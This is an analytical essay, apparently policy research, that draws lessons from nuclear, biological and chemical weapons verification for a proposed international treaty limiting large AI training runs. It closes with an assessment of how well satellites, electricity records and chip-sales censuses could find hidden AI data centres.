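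A nuclear test is easier to detect from abroad than a stored warhead. About 300 stations around the world monitor vibrations in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles. Analysts locate an explosion much as they would an earthquake, or use a model of the winds to trace the particles back to their source. The network is part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 and operates even though the treaty has never entered into force. If the treaty took effect, members could also request short-notice inspections of a suspect site, but 30 of the 51 states on its executive council would have to approve each one.

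### What the clean record can show

Baker examines the strongest widely used system of each type: safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections under the three missile treaties, and the test-ban sensors. None has a known major failure. Countries have made at most a few serious attempts to cheat, and the systems detected all of them.

That is a good record, but it is too short to prove much. If there were three attempts and inspectors detected all three, the record would still be compatible with a system that misses more than half of violations. A system that catches only 37% of them would detect three out of three about one time in twenty.

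Each of the known cases is also ambiguous. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors found traces of undeclared work there but couldn't uncover the details. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a missile the treaty banned, and Baker only tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. The sensors picked up all six North Korean nuclear tests, but North Korea announced them, and a small explosion that a government tried to conceal would be harder to detect.

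There may have been few attempts to cheat because governments expected inspectors to catch them, in which case the systems worked better than the small number of detections suggests. It may also be that few governments wanted to cheat. The track record doesn't show which explanation is right.

Some successful violations could also have gone undetected. Baker thinks there are probably few, because a state that wants to deter its enemies has good reason to reveal a new bomb, and because new leaders sometimes disclose what their predecessors hid. Israel and South Africa, however, were slow to announce their weapons. A lack of disclosures would be weaker evidence of compliance with a compute treaty, because a government might well find a secretly trained AI model more useful if its rivals didn't know about it.

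The older safeguards, without the Additional Protocol, have a much more informative record. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under these safeguards, but Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that inspectors failed to notice. If compute follows the same pattern, registered data centres will be easier to monitor, and the treaty's success will depend on finding unregistered ones.

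Baker is still cautiously optimistic about AI. Baker thinks verifying rules on very large training runs could be about as manageable as nuclear verification if engineers find ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and governments start early with a limited system that they can expand. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, but the improvements often followed a failure, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues could not tolerate a failure.

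### Iraq, North Korea and Libya

The failure of nuclear safeguards in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones that IAEA inspectors were visiting, but the inspectors had no mandate to inspect those buildings. The negotiators who designed the safeguards around 1970 had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any hidden facilities, that most countries couldn't build them, and that no government would accept inspectors who could go anywhere. The United States and its allies discovered how close Iraq was to a bomb only after defeating it in the 1991 Gulf War, which they fought over its invasion of Kuwait.

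Iraq was punished heavily, but at odd times. Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. The United Nations imposed sanctions within days of the invasion of Kuwait. After the Gulf War it kept them in place, made disarmament a condition for lifting them, and sent special teams to destroy what remained of the nuclear programme. The heaviest punishment, the invasion of 2003, came after Iraq had suspended its weapons work. A government would learn from this history that cheating is dangerous, but also that stopping may not prevent punishment.

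Soon after North Korea opened its declared facilities to inspectors in 1992, the IAEA found that the country had separated more plutonium than it had reported. Other governments spent the 14 years before its first nuclear test on negotiations, aid and threats. North Korea left the NPT in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has been under UN sanctions ever since. Early detection was of little use because no one found a response that was both effective and acceptable.

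Libya bought centrifuge technology from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and safeguards inspectors missed that too. In 2003, American and British officials intercepted a shipment of parts during secret talks with the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, who then gave up the programme. Western governments lifted sanctions in return. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and North Korea has cited this as a reason to keep its own weapons.

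### Iran up to the wars of 2025 and 2026

Iran's case is the most recent and probably the most useful, because inspectors knew a lot and other states used force. Iran had hidden enrichment work from the IAEA before 2002. Under a 2015 agreement, it accepted strict limits and applied the Additional Protocol. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then expanded its enrichment openly. Inspectors sampled three suspect sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

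By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to the IAEA estimate in EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60%, the stockpile would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nuclear power stations typically use uranium enriched to no more than 5%.

The day before, Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day and the United States later joined in. Over 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then refused to let inspectors back into the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil. A memorandum ended the fighting in June. AP's *US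 and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the draft American officials read to journalists required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and would have waived sanctions without permanently ending them.

Neither war settled the nuclear question. As of November, IAEA inspectors had visited only one Iranian site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency admits that it doesn't know exactly where the enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material. The IAEA has also noticed regular traffic at the entrance to nearby tunnels, where Iran is thought to keep its enriched uranium. President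 Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also ended the inspections. Before the strikes, the IAEA could state the size of the stockpile to the nearest hundred grams. Eighteen months later, it can't establish how much is left or where it is. Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and cite the IAEA's view that there is no technical obstacle to a visit. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect. That wording comes from *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. Whoever is right, a government that expects to be bombed has a reason to stop telling inspectors where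 its nuclear material is.

The same could happen with compute. An attack on a data centre would leave other states unsure how many chips had survived and who had them, and the inspectors who could have found out would probably be gone.

Enforcement also hurt the enforcers. The war had raised prices for American consumers, and Vice President JD Vance blamed it for Republican losses in the November midterm elections. And Iran is much weaker than the United States, whereas a compute treaty may need to be enforced against a great power.

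### Why so few states built the bomb

In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons capabilities in the 1970s. Only nine have nuclear weapons today. A secret study behind his forecast named eight likely candidates: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six. The study was quite good at identifying who might go first.

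Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine Asterisk that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of nuclear weapons and decided against building them. Technology was not the main obstacle, since even Pakistan and North Korea managed to build a bomb. The United States offered to protect allies that did without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. After India's test in 1974, exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on tighter controls, which made a bomb slower and more expensive to build. Governments that tried to build one also risked sanctions and air strikes. Pakistan's leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto spoke of eating "grass or leaves" to pay for the bomb, but most governments were unwilling to accept that much hardship.

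Robichaud thinks the norm against having the weapons may have mattered even more. This is hard to assess, because a country that feels safe under American protection can more easily act on principle. Regional agreements are a clearer case. Every country in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a treaty that made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which let neighbours reassure each other without an arms race.

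The superpowers were rivals, but they also had a selfish reason to cooperate, since neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion in the title of their 2015 article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. Washington and Beijing might also find it convenient to keep advanced chips away from everyone else, but accepting limits on themselves would be a different bargain.

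The restraint did not extend to India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which all built nuclear weapons. Each had a dangerous enemy and no protector that it fully trusted, and each was willing to accept the sacrifices needed to get the bomb. The first three never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it. The treaty's record looks better because the states that most wanted the weapon stayed outside it. A compute treaty could hardly survive if the United States or China stayed out.

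Still, four determined states don't refute Robichaud's account. About a dozen countries, including Sweden, Canada and Australia, seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s onwards, and most of them changed their minds. Most NPT members did have little reason to cheat, but this was partly because other governments had worked to weaken their reasons for building a bomb. The most important tool those governments used was a promise of protection. It will be hard to reuse for AI, because no country is strong enough to offer the United States or China protection in exchange for giving up advanced AI.

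The superpowers' limits on their own arsenals depended instead on the low value of extra warheads once each side could survive an attack and still destroy the other. If Russia had hidden 50 warheads above the New START limit of 1,550, it would have had about 3% more than the treaty allowed. If both countries had been limited to ten, the same 50 would have given Russia six times as many as the United States. As the permitted number falls towards zero, cheating becomes more tempting and verification has to be better.

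SORT, a 2002 treaty with no inspections of its own, shows how little verification a low-stakes limit may need. Baker reports that American intelligence agencies doubted they could confidently verify Russian compliance after START I expired, but expected Russia to comply anyway because its arsenal was so expensive to maintain. However, the superpowers had built extra warheads despite their low value, and had 57,000 between them at the end of the Cold War.

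### How much verification is enough

Even a precise calculation could not have settled the 1963 dispute over whether a complete test ban needed three inspections a year or seven. Suppose, for illustration, that seismologists recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year and five were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance, though real inspectors would start with the most suspicious tremors. Seven is clearly better, but negotiators would still have had to judge whether 28% was enough to deter cheating and whether 55% was enough to satisfy the Senate. The two sides never agreed on a number and settled for a partial ban.

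Nancy Gallagher's book *The Politics of Verification* (1999) examines the test-ban debates as political contests. People who disagree about whether a treaty is worth having usually also disagree about how closely to check it. Opponents can always ask for one more inspection, to which supporters can reply that no system is perfect.

Later treaties also show signs of political bargaining. New START required the two sides to share data from missile test flights because some senators associated the data with the success of START I and insisted on it, although the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, thought inspectors no longer needed it. START I allowed either side to suspend nearly all inspections while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. The negotiators accepted this, even though verification might have mattered most then, because neither military would let inspectors see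 where its missiles were hidden.

A compute treaty would face the same argument over what counts as adequate verification, and the argument would probably be more bitter. Senators who expect a hidden data centre to produce superintelligence will want near certainty, while those who think the danger is exaggerated may object to any inspectors.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the limits outlasted most of the verification. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) states that the United States and Russia have no agreed limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. It also mentions reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

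President Putin had offered to keep to the old limits while the two countries negotiated, but Trump declined. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial sharply critical of Trump, notes that the administration wants a broader agreement that includes China. No negotiations have started.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said that the statement had no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In one mildly encouraging sign, Xi did not repeat China's long-standing condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*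 (2026). Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked for a cut of 2,000 American weapons and that only about ten were needed.

American and Chinese officials have also met quietly this year to discuss American allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing. Their last formal meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023. China declined to hold another because the United States was sending weapons to Taiwan, a dispute that better inspections would not have resolved.

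## The bioweapons record: a ban without inspectors

In 1972 the great powers agreed to give up biological weapons completely, without inspectors. They have never agreed to give up nuclear weapons completely. Negotiators reached agreement on the Biological Weapons Convention easily, mainly because the United States had already decided that it didn't want the weapons. The treaty was hard to enforce. The Soviet Union violated it from the day it took effect in 1975, and other governments took nearly fifteen years to learn the extent of the violations.

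### Why the United States gave up the weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, more than two years before anyone signed the convention. Government departments had spent months reviewing the weapons, and National Security Council staff summarised the findings in October. The summary describes biological weapons as cheap, and potent enough that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles. But commanders could not predict the effects or confine them to the target, and infection took too long to develop for the weapons to be much use in retaliation. In an all-out nuclear war they would probably add nothing. The staff concluded that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility".

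Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep only defensive research. Politics also influenced the decision. The summary calls the political damage from a full capability unacceptable, and the National Security Archive says the administration was anxious to answer public criticism that the Vietnam War had intensified. One of the critics, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, gave Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness.

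The same officials were much less willing to give up chemical weapons. The United States had about 30,000 tons of them, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to keep some for retaliation, so that an enemy who used gas would also have to fight in masks and heavy clothing. Nixon kept them, and governments agreed to ban chemical weapons only in the 1990s, when they insisted on inspectors. This is fairly good evidence that weak incentives to keep biological weapons made that ban easier to agree on, because the superpowers accepted a ban without verification for the weapon they valued less.

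### Why the convention has no inspectors

Britain's first draft of the convention included on-site verification and a ban on research. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions when they negotiated the final text. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia used this procedure in 2022 to demand an investigation of laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

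Even with inspectors, the ban would have been hard to verify. Nuclear-style accounting would not work because bacteria multiply. A government could hand over almost all of its stock, keep one small sample and grow the rest back later, so there is no useful equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantities. Vaccine and food makers use much of the same equipment as a weapons programme, and a plant's operators can destroy the evidence and return to lawful work before a visit. If inspectors do find a dangerous organism, they still have to establish what it was for.

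Chips are much easier to account for than microbes because chips can't reproduce. A trained AI model is more like a bacterial culture, since anyone with one copy can make another.

In 1992 and 1993, experts from member states examined whether compliance with the convention could be verified. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) assesses 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, reading scientific journals, interviewing staff, taking samples and examining workers' health. No single measure could reliably separate banned work from permitted work. Some combinations did better, and the experts most often suggested pairing declarations with other measures, but certain weaknesses remained in every combination. Many measures also needed an agreed list of organisms and quantities, which the experts found difficult to draw up.

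The experts also heard about two trial inspections, one run by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and the other by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three countries reported that the visits had not compromised commercial secrets. The trials were a much weaker test of whether inspectors would catch a cheat, because the hosts were cooperating and had no weapons to hide.

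Inspections can uncover a secret biological weapons programme. United Nations inspectors exposed Iraq's in 1995, partly by noticing that the country had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. But those inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and they still took four years.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the country signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian drug and vaccine company. Estimates collected by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) put the total staff at roughly 35,000 to 42,000. The programme also had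 a standing capacity for breakout, with at least seven or eight reserve plants that could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

The documents behind the decision are still secret, so historians have reconstructed the motives from interviews with former scientists and knowledge of Soviet military planning. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives a central role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet genetics was decades behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed it in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and concluded that the quickest way to get it was to promise weapons. He is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that the party would refuse to pay for ten medicines, "But offer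 one weapon and you'll get full support."

Some officers in the Soviet armed forces thought that the old biological weapons programme had achieved little and that the growing nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary. Zilinskas thinks the programme's enthusiasts won partly by arguing that new genetic techniques would let the Soviet Union surprise an unprepared enemy, and partly by arguing that the Americans were already using those techniques. In their view, Nixon's announcement was a trick and the American work had moved to companies and universities.

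American intelligence had encouraged this belief. The FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information through a double agent until 1971, and some of it after November 1969 described a secret American programme that did not exist. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. However, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their joint history that false beliefs about America may have led Moscow to produce much more anthrax.

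These suspicions, whatever their effect, were hard to dispel without inspectors. The United States had stopped its bioweapons programme but had no accepted way to prove it. Regular visits to American laboratories might have weakened the case Ovchinnikov and the generals were making for a Soviet programme, although people who wanted one that badly could have claimed that the real work was somewhere else.

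### How the programme came to light

In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who studied the outbreak for years, thought the meat explanation plausible until a team of scientists was able to work in the city in 1992. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. Even with so many deaths, outside experts had argued about the cause for 13 years.

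Western governments learned far more from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's four major institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, followed in 1992, according to a presentation by the University of Maryland's security studies centre, CISSM (2013). The Soviet Union had employed tens of thousands of people on the programme for about 17 years before its first major defection. That is a reason to doubt that whistle-blowers would expose a secret AI project, although Soviet citizens could not travel or speak freely and many of the staff probably knew little about the purpose of their work.

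Exposure did not end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close it. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied that it existed. In a February 1991 report that Meselson quotes, President Bush told Congress that the Soviet Union was still violating the convention. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but did not replace the officials who had run it.

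In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British officials visit its military biological facilities. They visited four Russian sites on two trips, in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a British government answer to Parliament. Russian negotiators then stalled, and the talks ended in 1996. The United States and the European Union had more success by paying to convert many of the civilian laboratories to peaceful work, which gave their officials access. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014. Russian officials now say that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

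### Did the Soviet Union have a weak incentive?

By the standards of the 1969 American review, Moscow gained little from cheating. Its biological weapons could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and it already had thousands of nuclear warheads. But even a small gain can make cheating worthwhile when the penalty is small. By the earlier inequality, a government with a gain of only 1 and a penalty of 0.1 would still cheat unless the chance of detection was above 91%. The convention provided no inspectors, and when the violation came to light, other governments responded with appeals and later aid.

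The claim that states had weaker reasons to cheat on the biological ban is therefore true of the United States but only partly true of the Soviet Union. A weak incentive was enough for the Soviet Union because cheating carried so little risk. It is also rather crude to treat the state as a single actor. Ovchinnikov wanted laboratories, the generals wanted to match an imagined American programme, and neither needed to show that the weapons would win a war. AI researchers who lost their funding under a compute treaty could make a similar case to their own government, probably with better arguments.

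### The protocol that failed

In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating a protocol, a legally binding supplement for checking compliance. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a compromise text in late March 2001 (Brugger, *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*). Governments would have had to declare sites such as biodefence laboratories and certain vaccine plants, and a new organisation would have sent small teams to visit some of them. Members could also have asked the organisation to investigate a suspected violation. More than 50 of the 55 or so governments taking part supported finishing the negotiations on the basis of this text.

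The United States rejected the text on 25 July. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, Mahley, 2001). *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) adds a concern about export controls, which some members of the convention wanted to loosen. CBS News reported that Mahley ruled out accepting the draft even with changes.

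Mahley could be right on both counts, that the visits were too weak to catch cheats and that they were too intrusive to accept. A visit to a declared vaccine plant may reveal how the company makes its vaccine but nothing about a secret laboratory 500 miles away. This is the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

At a congressional hearing two weeks earlier, recorded in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001), the former ambassador James Leonard conceded that the protocol had clear flaws but argued that completing it would make the United States safer. The Dutch, Canadian and British trials also seem to weaken the business objection. The biodefence objection is harder to answer, because an inspector visiting a laboratory that studies how to protect soldiers from disease might learn which diseases the soldiers have no protection against.

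Japan's delegate said that the work would have to start all over again. Several other governments shared the blame with the United States, because they were withholding their agreement until they got concessions, and the talks might have stalled even without Mahley. Mahley also told reporters that the convention still bound all 143 of its members without a protocol (Washington File, 2001). The Soviet Union had violated the convention while bound by it.

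### The talks in 2026

Members put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group works by consensus, so any government can block its decisions. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the talks from Geneva, writes in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that most delegations broadly support the draft report but that Iran and Russia have raised objections. In August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" in a passage on verification.

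By the end of that session, delegates had agreed at least provisionally on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no government has to honour any part of the draft unless all of them adopt the whole. Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that without an agreement the process could implode and four years of work might be wasted.

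The draft would create one body to review new science and another to promote cooperation in biology. On verification, it mostly lists possible topics for later discussion. The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December with five working days to finish. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the convention provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Even if the session succeeds, the convention will lack one for some time. Dando and Whitby (2025) expect it to need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but they doubt that members will agree to them soon.

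### Chemical weapons: inspections that nobody requests

Unlike the biological convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states. Its inspectors have carried out thousands of routine inspections at commercial chemical plants and watched governments destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

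Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological ones, partly because armies need so much of them. The 1969 review noted that an attacker must deliver large quantities of a chemical agent, and that American intelligence knew more about foreign chemical programmes than biological ones. Stocks of thousands of tons need storage sites and take years to destroy, so inspectors have something to count. Large AI data centres are similarly easier to inspect than bioweapons laboratories. The OPCW's record also shows that companies can accept international inspectors, as long as the rules limit what they may look at.

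The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one member demands a short-notice visit to a suspect site in another. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that inspectors can set out within 12 hours and that the accused state cannot refuse them. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a visit only if three-quarters of its members vote against it, a much tougher rule than the nuclear test ban's, under which the council would have to approve each inspection. But the accused state can keep the team out of the site itself for up to 108 hours after it reaches the country. That might be long enough to clean a laboratory or drive away a few dozen chips, though not to empty a large data centre.

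No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. Britain had an obvious opportunity in 2018, when it accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent and of keeping a secret stock. It asked the OPCW to confirm what the poison was, but did not ask it to search Russia. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence sources. If the inspectors find nothing, their findings help clear the accused, who may then demand an inspection in return. The threat of a challenge may still deter some cheating, but it is hard to say how much, because no government has carried it out.

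Syria shows what the rest of the system can do. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had brought it close to an American air strike, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries removed and destroyed them within about a year, a remarkable achievement during a civil war. But Syria had not declared everything. OPCW investigators eventually found that its air force had killed people with sarin again in 2017 and dropped chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, on several towns. The other members imposed a very mild penalty in 2021, suspending Syria's right to vote in the organisation.

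Declared weapons were therefore fairly easy to deal with and hidden ones were not, which is also what happened under the older nuclear safeguards.

### Why so few states have biological weapons

Guthrie points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. Because the convention includes no verification, the remaining explanations are the norm against the weapons and a lack of demand for them.

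The norm against biological weapons clearly has some force. The Soviet Union went to great trouble to hide its programme and lie about it, and no government today claims a right to such weapons. But the Soviet Union still built them. The norm mainly made them shameful to admit to, which helps little if the danger is a secret project.

Comparing biological weapons with chemical weapons gives a rough way to separate the effect of the norm from the effect of low demand. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of both in war, and most people find both repellent. Yet Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s, and Syria used them against its own towns. Both governments wanted a weapon that worked within minutes and in a chosen place, qualities the American reviewers had found lacking in biological weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because chemical weapons are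 also less frightening to the side that uses them. But a similar norm held less well where demand was higher, so low demand probably explains most of the restraint on biological weapons.

Demand for bioweapons can change. Ovchinnikov persuaded the Soviet leadership that new science would make an unreliable weapon useful, and Guterres now warns that AI and biotechnology are making such weapons easier to develop and more destructive. A ban that depends mostly on low demand may not hold as the technology improves. Demand for advanced AI is already high, with companies and governments spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to get it.

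## Measurements: can hidden computing power be found?

Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors did well at declared sites but missed many hidden ones. Whether inspectors of AI compute could do better depends largely on how large a data centre must be for outsiders to notice it. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed the available methods and put that size at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts (MW) of power. Below that size, sites quickly become much harder to find. Even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if its owner is trying to hide it.

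They expect this search to fail before any other part of a treaty does. Once inspectors know where a chip is, they can monitor it however low the compute threshold is, and cut its power as a last resort. New chips come from so few factories that inspectors could track them from the start. The millions of chips that companies sold before the treaty would be harder to find, but inspectors would only have to find them once. If the tracking of new chips worked, a hidden site could get no replacements, and its old chips would slowly break down or become outdated.

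### Heat and electricity

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the owner has to remove. Cooling 10,000 H100s usually takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the chips fit in a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of towers beside such a small building therefore looks unusual in a satellite photograph.

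A site with 1,000 H100s draws about 1 MW and can use air-cooled chillers, the long boxes also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container, with the sort of air conditioning that 43% of American commercial buildings have. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but sites this small have no unusual features to photograph.

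Infrared cameras can help find larger data centres. The chips run day and night, so a working data centre stays within a narrow range of temperatures, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Scher and Thiergart also warn that satellites probably can't distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones.

Electricity records can also help identify a data centre, because its demand hardly changes at night, when most commercial buildings use much less power. At 10 MW there are fairly few candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size in the world, which is probably too low. Smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines are also candidates. At 0.1 MW the candidates would include millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone. This method also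 requires the utility to hand over its records, and a government that is cheating is unlikely to order it to do so.

### Clymer's satellite images

The 10 MW limit is based mainly on one experiment. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that predicts from a satellite image whether a building is a data centre. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

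Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

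Other considerations make the result look too optimistic. Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one, because even a good classifier will raise false alarms. Suppose a country has a million buildings of about the right size and the classifier mistakes one in a thousand of them for a data centre. Inspectors would then have 1,000 innocent buildings to check. If electricity records cleared 95% of them, 50 would be left, which is few enough to visit. (These numbers are invented, but they show why a second, independent source of evidence is worth so much.)

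Researchers who search for data centres miss some that are larger than 10 MW. The research institute Epoch AI maps data centres using news reports, satellite images, building permits and company documents. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI expects to miss some obscure sites and warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute. Epoch AI has far fewer sources of information than a treaty organisation would, since it has no inspectors, spies or access to utility records.

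Computing power is hard to measure from satellite images, even at a known site. Epoch AI estimates a site's power use from its visible cooling equipment, and TechSpot reports that the result can be off by a factor of two. An inspector with only satellite images might not be able to tell whether a cluster declared as 50,000 chips actually has 100,000.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

A treaty organisation could also use sales records to work out where the chips went. In *AI Chip Owners*, outside researchers at Epoch AI estimate total sales from the chip companies' revenue, then use company disclosures, press reports and analysts' estimates to divide the chips among owners. On the figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, this method traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to China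 and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that most of those 4.5 million chips could be traced with more work, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This limit is very high, since a million chips would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

Inspectors could use the census to compare the chips a country had bought with the chips it declared, much as United Nations inspectors checked Iraq's imports of bacterial growth medium. The comparison would have to be extremely accurate, because an error of one per cent in a count of 20.2 million chips is 202,000 chips, enough for 20 hidden clusters at the limit of what satellites can detect. Estimates based on revenue are unlikely to be that accurate, but a treaty organisation could demand the manufacturers' delivery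 records.

Estimates of who owns chips also don't necessarily show where the chips are. Epoch AI's ownership estimates for China leave out smuggled chips, which its *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Somebody bought those chips legally first, so the ownership estimates probably attribute some of them to companies in other countries.

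Epoch AI, a small institute using public information, had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings in November 2025. By September 2026 its map included 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the first is a share of chips and the second is a share of computing speed.

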